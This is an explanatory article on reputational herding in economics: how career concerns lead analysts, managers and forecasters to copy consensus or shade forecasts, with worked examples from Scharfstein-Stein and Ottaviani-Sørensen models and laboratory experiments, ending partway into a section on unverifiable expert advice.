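# Reputational herding: how career concerns shape what experts and forecasters say

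## What it means to herd for the sake of reputation

Reputational herding means matching the common view, against one's own evidence, to appear competent. Economists have studied it since about 1990, mostly among people who forecast or advise for a living: stock analysts, fund managers, economic forecasters, and committee members. Employers and clients can rarely see how good such a person's information is, so they pay and promote her based on what she said and what later happened. An expert who knows this has a reason to say what will help her reputation, and her listeners may then learn less than she knows.

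Suppose a stock analyst must publish a forecast of a company's earnings for next year. The other analysts covering the company expect about $2.00 a share, but she has spent a month talking to its suppliers, and what they told her suggests $3.00. She can publish $2.00 and match the others, publish $3.00 and attract attention, or choose a number in between.

Economists disagree about whether professional forecasters report what they really expect. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) cites Keane and Runkle, who argued that analysts' livelihoods depend on their accuracy, so their published numbers reflect their real expectations. It also cites Dean Croushore, who suspected in 1997 that some forecasters move their numbers toward the consensus to avoid bad publicity, while others make unusually bold forecasts to stand out.

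Models of reputational herding share a small vocabulary. The *state* is the company's actual earnings, which nobody knows yet. The analyst's *private signal* is evidence about the state that only she has, here what the suppliers told her. The *prior* is what everyone believes before she speaks, here an estimate centred on $2.00. Her *ability* is how accurate her private signals tend to be. The *evaluator* is whoever judges that ability and so decides her career, whether an employer, a client, the market, the public or her peers. The stakes can be large. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, point out that Alan Greenspan spent most of his career before joining the Federal Reserve Board running a firm that sold economic forecasts.

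### The honest forecast

An analyst who cared only about accuracy would not publish $3.00, because the suppliers may be wrong and the $2.00 that everyone expects also rests on evidence. Her best estimate lies between the two, closer to whichever she has more reason to trust.

Precision is the usual measure of that trust. It is one divided by the variance, so evidence that tends to land close to the truth has high precision and evidence that scatters widely has low precision. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the prior and the errors in the signal both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Write *m* for the prior mean and *n* for its precision, *s* for the signal and *t* for its precision. Then

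honest forecast = [t / (t + n)] × s + [n / (t + n)] × m

Suppose the standard deviation is 50 cents for the prior and $1 for the suppliers' hints. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so n is 4 and t is 1. The signal gets a weight of one fifth, and the honest forecast is $2.20. If her signal were as precise as the prior, the weight would be one half and the forecast would be $2.50.

So her honest forecast is closer to the consensus than her own evidence is, and a forecast near the consensus is not proof of herding. With the figures above, the standard deviation around the consensus is 50 cents for earnings but only about 22 cents for honest forecasts. When a company does far better than expected, honest analysts will mostly have guessed too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this for herding.

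But nobody should be able to predict the *forecast error* (the forecast minus the outcome) from an honest forecast. If the analyst's high forecasts were too high on average, she could do better by lowering them, and an honest analyst would already have done so.

Misreporting is therefore measured against the analyst's best estimate of $2.20, not against $3.00. An analyst who publishes $2.00 to protect her standing is herding, while one who publishes $2.60 is *anti-herding*, or exaggerating, because her forecast is further from the consensus than her best estimate is.

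### Career concerns

The reason to publish anything other than $2.20 comes from a 1982 model by Bengt Holmström that had nothing to do with forecasts. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999) considers a worker whose pay does not depend directly on what she produces. Employers do not know how able she is, so they revise their opinion as they watch her output and set her next wage accordingly. Good work today brings higher pay later, although no contract promises it, so she has a motive to take actions that employers cannot see in order to look more able.

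Economists call this motive *career concerns*. It weakens with age because, as *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* explains, people with longer careers ahead gain more from changing the market's beliefs about them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), from the year Holmström shared the economics prize, warns that people starting out may work too hard while older colleagues slack off.

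Bengt Holmström found that workers' concern for the market's opinion removes the incentive problem completely only under special conditions. It can also make matters worse, because people may advertise their quality to the market at their firm's expense. The worker cares about the value of her reputation and the firm about its profits, and in Holmström's account the two may be only weakly related. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* reports that Eugene Fama had argued, less formally, something like the view that career concerns always serve the employer.

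In Holmström's model, a worker chooses how much effort to make, and her employer cannot observe it. An adviser has information that her employer cannot observe, and she chooses what to report. The gap between private and shared interests is more troublesome in the adviser's case, because a distorted report usually does not help the employer, whereas extra effort usually does.

### What the evaluator can infer

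Suppose a manager must decide whether to invest in a project. Her private signal is either good or bad, and it is right 70 percent of the time. An evaluator sees her decision and later sees how the project turned out. He thinks better of her if the signal he believes she had matches the outcome.

In an equilibrium, the manager has no reason to change her behaviour given how the evaluator interprets it, and the evaluator interprets it correctly. In a *separating* equilibrium, her choice depends on her signal. She invests after a good signal and stays out after a bad one, so anyone who watches her can infer what she knew. In a *pooling* equilibrium, she makes the same choice whatever her signal, so an observer can't learn anything about the signal from her choice.

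Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, derive the condition for separation in a case like this one. If the signal is right 70 percent of the time, everyone's initial estimate of the chance of success must lie between 30 and 70 percent. If that estimate is 50 percent, a bad signal lowers the manager's to 30 percent, and she stays out to show the evaluator that she expects failure.

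If everyone instead puts the chance of success at 80 percent, perhaps because several other managers have already invested, a bad signal lowers the manager's estimate only to about 63 percent. She still thinks success is more likely than not, so she wants the evaluator to believe her signal was good, and she invests. A manager with a good signal also invests, so an evaluator who understands this learns nothing from either decision.

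In some intermediate equilibria, an expert can credibly convey the direction of her signal but not its strength, so a listener learns that she is more optimistic than the consensus but not by how much.

### Four reasons why experts agree

Reputation is only one explanation for a consensus. Imagine twenty analysts who all recommend buying the same share.

Analysts who agree may have read the same evidence. If interest rates rise suddenly, many investors will cut their holdings of shares at about the same time without looking at one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious" herding. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, do not count it as herding, because no one has influenced anyone else. Nothing is wrong with such agreement, and it may well be correct. But if twenty analysts all rely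 on one published report, their agreement provides no more evidence than the report itself.

The analysts may instead have learned from each other. This is *statistical herding*, also called an informational cascade, and Bikhchandani and Sharma explain it with an example. Angela, Bob and Claire decide in turn whether to invest in something that is equally likely to do well or badly. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Angela's signal is good, so she invests. Bob invests if his signal is good; if it is bad, it cancels Angela's and he tosses a coin. Suppose he invests.

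Claire now reasons that Angela had a good signal and that Bob probably did. Even if her own signal is bad, it only cancels Angela's, and Bob's choice still favors investing, so she invests whatever she has seen. David, who comes next, can therefore learn nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision she did and also invests, as does everyone after him. Each of them acts sensibly on the available evidence, and none cares about reputation, yet the group can easily be wrong. If each signal is right 55 percent of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong with probability 0.434, hardly better than the 0.45 for one person acting alone. Twenty "buy" ratings that arose this way would reflect rather less than two analysts' private evidence.

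In *reputational herding*, the analysts recommend the share because of how a lone "sell" would look. This is hard to distinguish from a cascade, and the same people may be doing both, but the motives differ and so can the results. The earlier project with an 80 percent prior shows how, if a failure costs three times what a success earns. An owner investing her own money would follow her signal. After a bad one, she would expect to lose nearly half of what a success would bring in, so she would stay out. A manager who cares only about her reputation considers which outcome is more likely, not how much money each involves. Success is still more likely after the bad signal, so she invests.

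The reverse is also possible. An owner may follow an earlier investor because the possible gain is large, while a manager concerned with her reputation can still act on her own signal at the same odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that either kind of herding can occur without the other.

Finally, the analysts' pay may depend on pleasing a client. If each of the twenty worked for a bank that hoped to win business from the company they rate, they would all recommend its shares, regardless of their own opinions or what their colleagues did. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, organises much of the theory of expert advice around the difference between experts like these, who care what their listeners do, and experts with career concerns, who care what their listeners think of them.

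Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper provides the standard model of an expert with an interest in the listener's decision. The expert knows the state exactly but wants the listener to act somewhat differently than the listener would choose to. She therefore cannot credibly reveal the exact state. At best she can indicate which of a limited number of ranges it falls in, and communication becomes less informative as their interests diverge. If they diverge far enough, a "buy" recommendation gives the listener no information.

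An outsider who sees only the twenty ratings cannot tell which of these explanations is true, and so cannot tell how much evidence supports the ratings. Researchers can try to remove the effect of public news from the data, but Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that any remaining agreement may come from cascades, reputation or pay, which are difficult to separate without knowing what the participants privately expected. Later researchers devised more precise tests for stock analysts, whose forecasts can be compared with the outcomes.

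### Blame, silence and dissent

Career concerns do not always push people toward the crowd. The models and professions examined below show three patterns, and more than one can appear in the same profession.

One reason to herd is to *share blame*. An expert who is wrong along with her peers may lose less standing than one who is wrong alone, particularly if evaluators assume that able people tend to see the same thing. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built their 1990 model of two managers on that assumption.

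Another is *holding back information*, which can happen even when a forecaster has no peers to copy. She still wants to appear better informed than she is. Her listeners know this and discount what she tells them, so she can convey only a coarse version of her evidence.

The last is *dissent for visibility*. If the most accurate forecaster gets most of the attention, a forecaster gains much more from being right alone than from being right along with others. Marinovic and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which exaggerating lowers a forecaster's chance of winning but makes her more visible if she does win. The analyst with the talkative suppliers might therefore publish $2.60, knowing that $2.20 is the better guess.

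## Two managers and one investment: sharing the blame

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that a manager may copy another manager's investment and ignore good evidence of his own simply because employers judge his ability by his decisions. Copying is then sensible for him, but society loses by it. They had in mind corporate investment, the stock market and decisions inside firms.

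### The model

Ann and Ben run different companies, and each must decide whether to invest in the same new line of business. The state is the level of demand, which can be high or low. Investing makes money if demand is high and loses money if it is low. A manager who doesn't invest neither gains nor loses.

Each manager is either smart or dumb (the paper's own terms), and neither knows which they are. A smart manager's private signal is evidence about demand, while a dumb manager's is noise, equally likely to be good whether demand will be high or low.

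Ann decides first. Ben sees her decision but not the signal behind it, then makes his own. Later everyone learns whether demand was high. Employers use both decisions and the outcome to revise their estimates of how likely each manager is to be smart. Each manager wants only to make employers' estimate of them as high as possible, and doesn't care about the company's profits.

The model also needs an assumption about how the managers' signals are related. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes smart managers as observing a piece of the same truth and dumb ones as observing unrelated noise. Smart managers can still be wrong, because an investment's value depends partly on unpredictable events. For example, two smart managers might read the market correctly and both lose money when a war cuts off their supplies. Smart managers therefore tend to make the same mistakes,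 whereas two dumb managers do so only by chance.

### Wrong together and wrong alone

Suppose that half of all managers are smart. Smart managers' signals are right 90 percent of the time and dumb managers' signals 50 percent. High and low demand are equally likely at the start, and two smart managers always see the same signal.

Ann's signal is right 70 percent of the time, the average of 90 and 50. If she acts on it, employers raise their estimate of the chance that she is smart from 0.50 to 0.64 if she turns out to be right, and lower it to 0.17 if she turns out to be wrong. Their estimate will average 0.50 if she follows her signal and only 0.31 if she goes against it, so she follows it. Ben can therefore work out her signal from her decision.

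Now suppose Ann invests, but Ben's signal is bad. To see what he will do, start by assuming that employers expect him to act on his own signal. If he stays out and demand is high, he was wrong alone. Employers will reason that he and Ann can't both be smart, because then they would have seen the same thing. Three cases remain, all equally likely at the start:

- Ann is smart and Ben is dumb. The chance that she gets a good signal and he gets a bad one is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
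- Ben is smart and Ann is dumb. The chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- Both are dumb. The chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

These add up to 0.75, and Ben is smart in only 0.05 of it, so his reputation falls to 0.07.

If Ben invests along with Ann and demand is low, employers will think that both had good signals and that both signals were wrong. The probability of both being wrong is 0.10 if both managers are smart, since smart managers see the same signal. It is 0.05 if only Ann is smart, 0.05 if only Ben is, and 0.25 if neither is. These four figures add up to 0.45, and the two for the cases where Ben is smart add up to 0.15. Employers therefore put the probability that he is smart at 0.15/0.45, or 0.33. The same method gives his reputation when he is right.

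| Employers' estimate that Ben is smart | Ben did the same as Ann | Ben did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ben was wrong | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Ben's bad signal cancels Ann's good one, so he thinks high and low demand are equally likely. He invests because he can expect about 0.50 from following her and only 0.33 from dissenting. Dissenting is worth less because being wrong alone is far worse for him than being wrong with Ann, while being right alone is worth only slightly less than being right with her. If Ann had stayed out and his signal had been good, he would have stayed out too.

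The 0.33 from dissenting arises because at least one of the managers must be dumb when their signals conflict, and Ben is the smart one in just one of the three remaining cases. Dissenting would reveal the conflict to employers, but Ben can hide it by following.

Employers who understand this will expect Ben to copy Ann. They therefore learn nothing about his signal from his decision, and their estimate of him stays at 0.50 whether the investment succeeds or fails. Their estimate of Ann still falls to 0.17 if it fails, because she did act on her signal. So in equilibrium Ben escapes the blame rather than sharing it. He doesn't dissent because employers would take dissent as a sign that his signal conflicted with Ann's.

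This is milder than John Maynard Keynes's 1936 claim that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In the example, Ben's reputation is 0.60 after unconventional success and 0.33 after conventional failure. He still herds because he can't be sure of succeeding. In *Gregarious Analysts*, Bedke, Bizer and Spiwoks (2008) read Keynes as saying that people will dismiss a lone success as a fluke, which would make the case for herding stronger than in the example.

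The model has other equilibria, some of them odd. Since managers don't care about profits, investing and staying out are only messages to employers. Moreno de Barreda points out that Ben could do the opposite of Ann every time, and employers would learn nothing from that either. Scharfstein and Stein ruled this out by assuming that each message goes with the investment decision that is better for the owners.

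### Does herding need correlated signals?

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on smart managers making the same mistakes. Suppose instead that each smart manager's signal in the example is still right 90 percent of the time, but that two smart managers' errors are independent. Ann's decision then doesn't affect how employers judge Ben once they know the outcome. They rate him 0.64 if he was right and 0.17 if he was wrong. When his signal conflicts with Ann's, both outcomes are equally likely, so he expects 0.40 whatever he does and might as well follow his signal.

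Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a 2000 comment on the paper that this tie occurs only because high and low demand were equally likely at the start.

Suppose instead that everyone begins by giving high demand a 60 percent chance. Ann gets a good signal and invests, which raises the estimate to about 78 percent. Ben's bad signal brings his own estimate back down to 60 percent. If employers expect him to act on his signal, then

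following Ann: 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.45

dissenting: 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.36

So he invests even though the signals are independent. If a successful investment earns 1 and a failed one loses 2, his company's expected profit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. An owner who had seen both signals would not have invested. Ann gets a good signal and Ben a bad one about 21 percent of the time.

If Ann had stayed out, Ben would have followed his own signal. A good signal would have brought his estimate back up to 60 percent, so he would have invested, while a bad one would have kept him out. With a prior of 60 percent, he ignores his signal only when Ann's decision agrees with what everyone already expected. If the prior were slightly below 50 percent, he would act on his signal after she invested and ignore it after she stayed out.

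This happens because Ben faces the same limit as the single manager earlier, who revealed her signal only if the initial estimate lay between 30 and 70 percent. When the prior is 50 percent, Ann's investment raises Ben's initial estimate to exactly 70 percent, the top of that range, and any higher prior puts his estimate above it.

Scharfstein and Stein chose an even prior so that a manager would learn nothing about her own ability from her signal alone. This requires smart and dumb managers to receive good signals equally often. With a prior of 60 percent, smart managers get good signals 58 percent of the time and dumb ones 50 percent, so a good signal is also slight evidence that the manager is smart. Ottaviani and Sørensen saw no clear role for this requirement. It holds at only one prior, and if it holds for Ann it can't also hold for Ben, because her decision has already changed the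 estimate.

The tie also disappears under an even prior if signals are a little more varied. Ottaviani and Sørensen let some signals carry no information and kept everything else symmetrical and independent. If one signal in five carries no information and smart managers are otherwise right 90 percent of the time, Ben copies Ann whatever he sees.

Correlation still makes herding more likely. When signals are independent, Ann's decision changes only what Ben believes about demand. When smart managers' signals are correlated, it also changes what employers will think of him after each outcome, and both effects push him toward copying her.

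Correlation is essential in some cases. If Ann and Ben were investing in unrelated businesses, he would learn nothing about his own prospects from her decision, and he would copy her only if employers thought smart managers tended to get similar signals. But Ottaviani and Sørensen find it hard to see why signals about unrelated businesses should be similar.

Correlation can also matter when managers know something about their own ability. Suppose Ben privately knows that he has a better than even chance of being smart. With the example's numbers, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that he still copies Ann against his own signal if that chance is below about 60 percent when signals are independent, or below about 67 percent when smart managers always see the same thing. Between 60 and 67 percent, he herds only because of the correlation. A more confident manager has a reason to dissent,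 which becomes important for fund managers.

Researchers may be able to distinguish reputational herding from herding that comes from learning from others by looking at how correlated the experts' information is. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later paper on stock analysts, presents a model in which experts are more likely to herd for reputation's sake when their information is highly correlated. In the same model, experts with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own signals more and lose less from a bad outcome.

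### Owners and managers can herd in different cases

An owner weighs the money at stake and a manager weighs only his reputation, so in Ben's position either one can herd when the other would not.

In the original example with an even prior, if Ann has invested and the next signal is bad, high and low demand are equally likely. If a success earns 1 and a failure loses 2, an owner can expect to lose 0.5 by investing, so she stays out and there is no statistical herding. But if smart managers see the same signal, Ben herds for reputational reasons. He invests because being wrong alone would damage his reputation so much.

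Now suppose that a success earns 2, a failure loses only 1, and signals are independent. The owner can expect to gain 0.5 even after a bad signal. She would gain more after a good one, so this time she herds, investing whatever her signal is. Ben expects the same reputation from either decision, so he can still follow his signal rather than herd.

The manager's choice in the second case costs his company 0.5 on average, but it helps anyone who decides after him because it reveals his signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that delegating decisions to managers may therefore help information spread. If gains and losses are equal and signals are independent, owners and managers behave alike, since both then consider only which outcome is more likely.

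With only two decision-makers, the owner's herding is also harmless. Ann's decision fully reveals her signal, so an owner who follows her is using all the available evidence. Ben has the same evidence but may still choose the worse investment. In longer sequences, such as the cascade described earlier, even owners can herd into the worse investment.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments can settle questions that data on real managers usually can't, because the experimenter controls what each person knows and how she is paid. Bedke and colleagues recruited 138 people in Göttingen, mostly students, to forecast a share price 24 times. Before each forecast, participants saw a suggestion from a computer program that was right half the time and a forecast from an imaginary community of analysts.

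Students earned 10 cents whenever they matched the community, whether or not it was right. A correct forecast that differed from the community's earned €1, and an incorrect one earned nothing. Students could be wrong on their own four times without further penalty, but the fifth time they lost their job in the game and the whole bonus they had built up. The most profitable plan was to follow the program until they had made four such mistakes, and then to match the community.

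Of the 138 participants, 108 followed that plan, though many of them sometimes joined the herd before they had to. Another five disliked risk so much that staying with the community throughout was reasonable for them. Nineteen joined the herd too early, and six refused to join it and lost everything. Bedke and colleagues took this as solid support for reputational herding. But the experimenters set the rules so that participants could lose their job for being wrong alone and faced no penalty for being wrong with others. The results are good evidence that people respond to such a penalty, but the experiment did not test whether employers impose it.

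Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, let participants act as the employers. They tested a theory by Amil Dasgupta and Andrea Prat that puts career concerns into a market with changing prices. Three investors in turn buy one of two assets. One asset will be worth 10 points and the other nothing. As in the example above, half the investors get signals that are right 90 percent of the time and half get signals that are right 50 percent of the time, but here the signals are independent.

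Ninety students in Heidelberg first made these choices for trading profits alone. In a second round, 30 of them became employers, who saw the investments and the outcome and bid to hire each investor. An employer who hired an able investor received 20 points, so the theory predicted a wage of 12.86 for an investor who had chosen the successful asset and 3.33 for one who had not. These wages are the 0.64 and 0.17 from above, multiplied by 20.

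The test is what the third investor does when the first two have bought the same asset and her own signal favours the other one. The popular asset now costs 9.3 points but, given her signal, is worth only 7 on average, so buying it loses 2.3. The unpopular asset breaks even, so she should follow her signal if there are no employers. But employers who expect copying will pay her 10 points whatever happens if she copies, and only about 6.2 on average if she dissents. She should then copy the others, because the extra wage of about 3.8 points exceeds the trading loss by about 1.5.

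Participants stated in advance what they would do in every situation. Sixty of them were investors in both rounds, and each faced the test twice, once for each asset. They copied the crowd in 57 of 120 decisions when there were no employers and in 50 of 120 when there were. The difference was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Something other than career concerns led participants to copy the crowd in nearly half of these decisions, and Roider and Voskort attribute this to plain imitation.

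The employers behaved somewhat as Scharfstein and Stein would expect. On average, they offered a third investor about 3.4 points if she had been wrong along with both of the others, but about 1.7 if she had been wrong alone. They offered about 9.4 if she had been right along with the others and 10.0 if she had been right alone. But the offers varied widely. And because the signals were independent, employers had no reason to think that able investors made the same mistakes. They may have assumed that an investor who agreed with the others was copying them.

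Roider and Voskort attribute the lack of more herding under these wages to earlier investors not always following their own signals. About a fifth of second investors with a contrary signal copied the first, so two matching purchases were weaker evidence than the theory assumed. A third investor who foresaw this, and who knew what employers would actually offer, would have lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points by copying.

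Every participant also played the round without employers first and could keep a copy of those decisions for the second round, which may have encouraged people to repeat them. Neither experiment gave able participants the same signal, so the shared mistakes central to Scharfstein and Stein's explanation played no part in either.

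## One forecaster judged against the outcome: why honest reporting breaks down

Ben herded because Ann had moved first. In 2006, Ottaviani and Sørensen studied a forecaster who has nobody to copy. She publishes a forecast, and the evaluator later compares it with the outcome to judge how good her evidence was. They found that she still can't credibly report exactly what she expects.

The model is called *reputational cheap talk*. Economists call talk cheap when what a speaker says has no direct effect on her. The forecaster can publish any number equally easily, and her choice matters to her only because it affects the evaluator's opinion of her.

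### The temptation to shade

Suppose an economist must forecast next year's growth. The prior is centred on 2 percent and her private signal is 4 percent. Each has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the precisions t and n are both 1 and her honest forecast is the average, 3 percent. Neither she nor the evaluator knows how able she is.

Suppose the evaluator trusts the forecaster to be honest. He expects her forecast to be halfway between the prior of 2 percent and her signal, so when she publishes 3 percent, he infers that her signal was 4 percent. Once the growth figure is out, he compares it with her signal rather than her forecast, because half the forecast comes from the prior, which everyone had, and only the signal shows how good her own evidence was.

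She expects growth of 3 percent, so she expects him to conclude that her signal was a point too high. She would rather he thought it was 3 percent, because that is her best guess of growth. An honest forecaster with that signal would publish 2.5 percent, so she publishes 2.5 percent. This reduces the average squared distance between the outcome and the signal he attributes to her from 1.5 to 0.5.

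In effect she applies the weight on her signal twice. She uses it once to get from her signal to her best estimate, and again to find the forecast that an honest person with that estimate as her signal would have made:

tempting forecast = [t / (t + n)]² × s + (1 − [t / (t + n)]²) × m

The stock analyst with the talkative suppliers gave her signal a weight of one fifth. Squaring it gives one twenty-fifth, so she would publish $2.04 instead of her honest estimate of $2.20. For a given surprise, the gap between the honest and published forecasts is largest when the signal and the prior are equally precise, as in the growth example, where a surprise of two points leads the forecaster to publish half a point less than her honest estimate. The gap disappears if the signal is perfect or there is no prior information, because the best estimate is then the signal itself.

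### What a rational evaluator can learn

An evaluator who knows about the shading can undo it. He reads 2.5 percent as a signal of 4, so she again expects him to find her signal a point too high. She therefore publishes 2.25 percent, the number he now associates with a signal of 3. If he expects that too, she goes to 2.125 percent. As long as he can infer her exact signal from her forecast, she wants him to think it was less surprising than it was. The process settles only when she publishes 2 percent whatever her signal, so that he learns nothing from her forecast.

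So in equilibrium the evaluator can never work out the forecaster's exact signal. He can still learn something, because there is another equilibrium in which she says only whether her signal was above or below 2 percent. He thinks better of her if growth turns out to be on the side she named, so she does best to name the more likely side. With a signal of 4 percent, she puts the chance of growth above 2 percent at about 92 percent. With a signal of 2.1 percent, she puts it at only about 53 percent. Both chances are better than even, so she has no reason to lie and says "above" in either case.

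A listener who hears "above" should expect growth of 2.56 percent, which is the average honest forecast of someone whose signal exceeded 2 percent. After "below" he should expect 1.44 percent. In general the two values are

m ± √(2t / [πn(t + n)])

which in the example comes to 2 ± √(1/π). If the forecaster puts her message in the form of a growth forecast, she can therefore say "about 2.6 percent" or "about 1.4 percent" and nothing else.

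Economists with signals of 2.1, 4 and 6 percent would honestly forecast growth of 2.05, 3 and 4 percent, but in this equilibrium they all publish 2.6. Some overstate what they expect and others understate it, but the differences cancel out over many forecasts, so growth averages about 2.6 percent after a forecast of 2.6. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore describe equilibrium forecasts as imprecise but not shaded.

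The variance of the forecasts shows how much precision she loses. It is 0.50 for honest forecasts and 0.32 for two-value ones, or 64 percent of the honest level. (The ratio is 2/π for any t and n.) The listener loses information in the same proportion. His uncertainty about growth has a variance of 1 before the forecast. An honest forecast would cut it to 0.50, but a two-value forecast cuts it only to 0.68.

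This kind of distortion is hard to find in data. The forecaster passes the test of honesty from the first section because nobody can predict her error from her forecast. To show that she left out information, a researcher would need to know her private signal and find that it still helped predict growth after accounting for her forecast, but researchers rarely know forecasters' private signals.

Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that every equilibrium loses some information and that theirs is the only one with exactly two messages, but they did not rule out equilibria in which the forecaster uses more than two.

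Forecasters can still end up shading their forecasts if evaluators are too trusting, or if the forecasters also care directly about being accurate. In the second case, the number a forecaster publishes matters to her apart from its effect on her reputation, and she may choose one somewhat closer to the prior than her honest forecast.

### How far the problem extends

The growth example assumes bell-shaped distributions. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, dropped that assumption and found that full honesty is impossible for nearly any prior and nearly any way of valuing reputation, if signals vary continuously and carry some information about ability.

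The manager in the first section, by contrast, revealed her signal whenever the prior lay between 30 and 70 percent, because she had only two possible signals. She could misreport only by claiming the opposite of what she had seen, and a mild temptation was not enough to make her do that. An expert whose evidence varies by degree can give in to a mild temptation by adjusting the report slightly.

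Honest reporting is still possible in a few cases. Suppose an analyst receives a tip about a company's exact earnings from someone who has either seen the accounts or made the number up. Any other number has practically no chance of being exactly right, so she reports the tip. Honest reporting is also possible when nobody has any prior information, but professional forecasters are almost never in that position.

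Adding rivals doesn't by itself make reports more honest. If their signals are independent, each forecaster faces the same problem as she would alone, even when she cares about her reputation relative to theirs. Whether she knows her own ability matters more. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert who does may exaggerate instead.

The forecaster gains nothing on average when honest reporting breaks down. A rational evaluator's opinion of her must average out to what it was at the start, so if her payoff is proportional to her reputation, she does equally well on average in every equilibrium. But her client makes decisions with poorer information, and future employers learn less about whom to hire. She would lose nothing on average if she could commit to honesty before seeing her signal. Once she has seen it, however, she has a reason to misreport it, and the evaluator knows that.

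### Why not just score the forecasts?

The evaluator could remove the temptation by promising in advance to judge her only by the distance between her forecast and the outcome. She expects growth of 3 percent, so she would publish 3 percent. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a naive evaluator who mistakes her forecast for her raw signal also gets an honest forecast, though unintentionally, because he too judges her only by that distance.

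But the employer would later want to break the promise. Suppose Maria honestly forecasts 3 percent growth, Tom honestly forecasts 2.5 percent, and growth turns out to be 3 percent. As far as anyone knows, their signals were equally precise. Maria gets a perfect score under the promised rule. But an employer who knows that both were honest can work out that her signal was 4 percent and Tom's was 3, so Tom had the better evidence, and an employer who wants the abler forecaster should hire him. Forecasters who expect employers to think this way will start shading their forecasts again.

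A single employer might commit in advance to a written bonus scheme. The many employers in a labour market have made no such commitment, so each can use everything they know about a candidate. Newspapers that run forecasting contests do fix their rules beforehand, but they celebrate only the closest forecast, which tempts forecasters to exaggerate.

### Do people shade, and do evaluators notice?

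In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested a simple version of the model at Bocconi University in Milan. Each of the 94 participants played 64 rounds in a fixed role, as either reporter or evaluator, and changed partners at random.

In each round the reporter drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. The ball had a hidden core, whose colour was the state, and a coloured shell, which was her signal. In the informative urn every shell matched its core, and in the uninformative urn the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The prior probability of a blue core was 60 percent in half the rounds and 80 percent in the rest.

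The reporter then named a colour to the evaluator. She had to report a blue shell truthfully, but she could call an orange shell blue. The evaluator saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. He earned more, on average, for better estimates, and she earned one euro cent for each percentage point of his estimate.

A shell's color matches its core's three times in four, so in theory honest reporting is possible only when the prior probability of a blue core is between 25 and 75 percent. When a reporter draws an orange shell and the evaluator trusts her, she can expect 44 cents from telling the truth and 22 from saying "blue" if the prior is 60 percent. If the prior is 80 percent, the core is still more likely to be blue despite the orange shell, and she can expect 38 cents from saying "blue" and 29 from telling the truth.

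Even with the 60 percent prior, the forecaster will report honestly only if the evaluator expects her to. An evaluator who expects her to say "blue" every time will rate her at 50 percent when she says it, so she does better by saying it.

The results below come from the last 16 rounds that participants played with each prior. The calculated ratings are what an evaluator would give if they knew how often reporters actually told the truth and applied probability correctly.

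| | 60 percent prior | 80 percent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters' plans that were truthful | 49% | 37% |
| Truthfulness implied by evaluators' ratings (median) | 50% | 65% |
| Average rating when "blue" was right | 54 | 56 |
| Calculated rating when "blue" was right | 57 | 55 |
| Average rating when "blue" was wrong | 35 | 30 |
| Calculated rating when "blue" was wrong | 40 | 44 |

Reporters misreported more when the prior was stronger, as the theory predicts, and the difference was statistically significant. But they misreported about half the time even when honesty was possible. Meloso and colleagues found that 41 percent of reporters mostly misreported with either prior, while 30 percent mostly told the truth with either, perhaps because they dislike lying. Only 15 percent switched from telling the truth to misreporting as the prior grew stronger.

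Evaluators only partly accounted for this misreporting. They gave a wrong "blue" a rating above zero, whereas an evaluator who fully trusted the reports would have given it zero. With the 60 percent prior, they judged the reporters' honesty about right. With the 80 percent prior, reporters were less honest than with the 60 percent prior, but evaluators treated them as more honest.

Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave like this if they took an accurate report as a sign of honesty. With the 80 percent prior, "blue" was right in 522 of 639 reports, whether or not the reporter had seen a blue shell. The mistake made misreporting less profitable, because evaluators punished a wrong "blue" more than they should have, but misreporting was still profitable with the 80 percent prior.

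In a further treatment, 47 new reporters faced a computer that treated every report as truthful. The share of truthful plans rose to about 66 percent when the prior was 60 percent and hardly changed when it was 80 percent. Another 48 reporters faced a computer that started with no fixed assumption about their honesty and learned from experience, and they behaved much as reporters did with human evaluators. So distrust seems to account for some of the dishonesty.

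The theory can't account for all of the misreporting. When the computer treated every report as truthful, a third of plans were untruthful, even though calling an orange shell "blue" halved a reporter's expected pay with the 60 percent prior. The rules allowed misreporting only toward the more likely colour, so the experiment could not have detected exaggeration. The change in misreporting between the two priors is better evidence for the theory than the total amount. Meloso and colleagues conclude that firms should trust an expert more when the outcome is more uncertain.

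### Advice that nobody can check

The growth forecaster can't avoid being judged, because the growth figure will come out whatever she says. Many advisers can avoid this. For example, if an engineer advises against a project and the company drops it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, show that such an adviser will be too cautious even if she wants exactly what her organisation wants and doesn't mind risk. In their numerical example, a successful project gains as much as a failed one loses, so a project is worth doing if its chance of success is above 50 percent. Half of all advisers are highly able, and the adviser doesn't know whether she is one of them.

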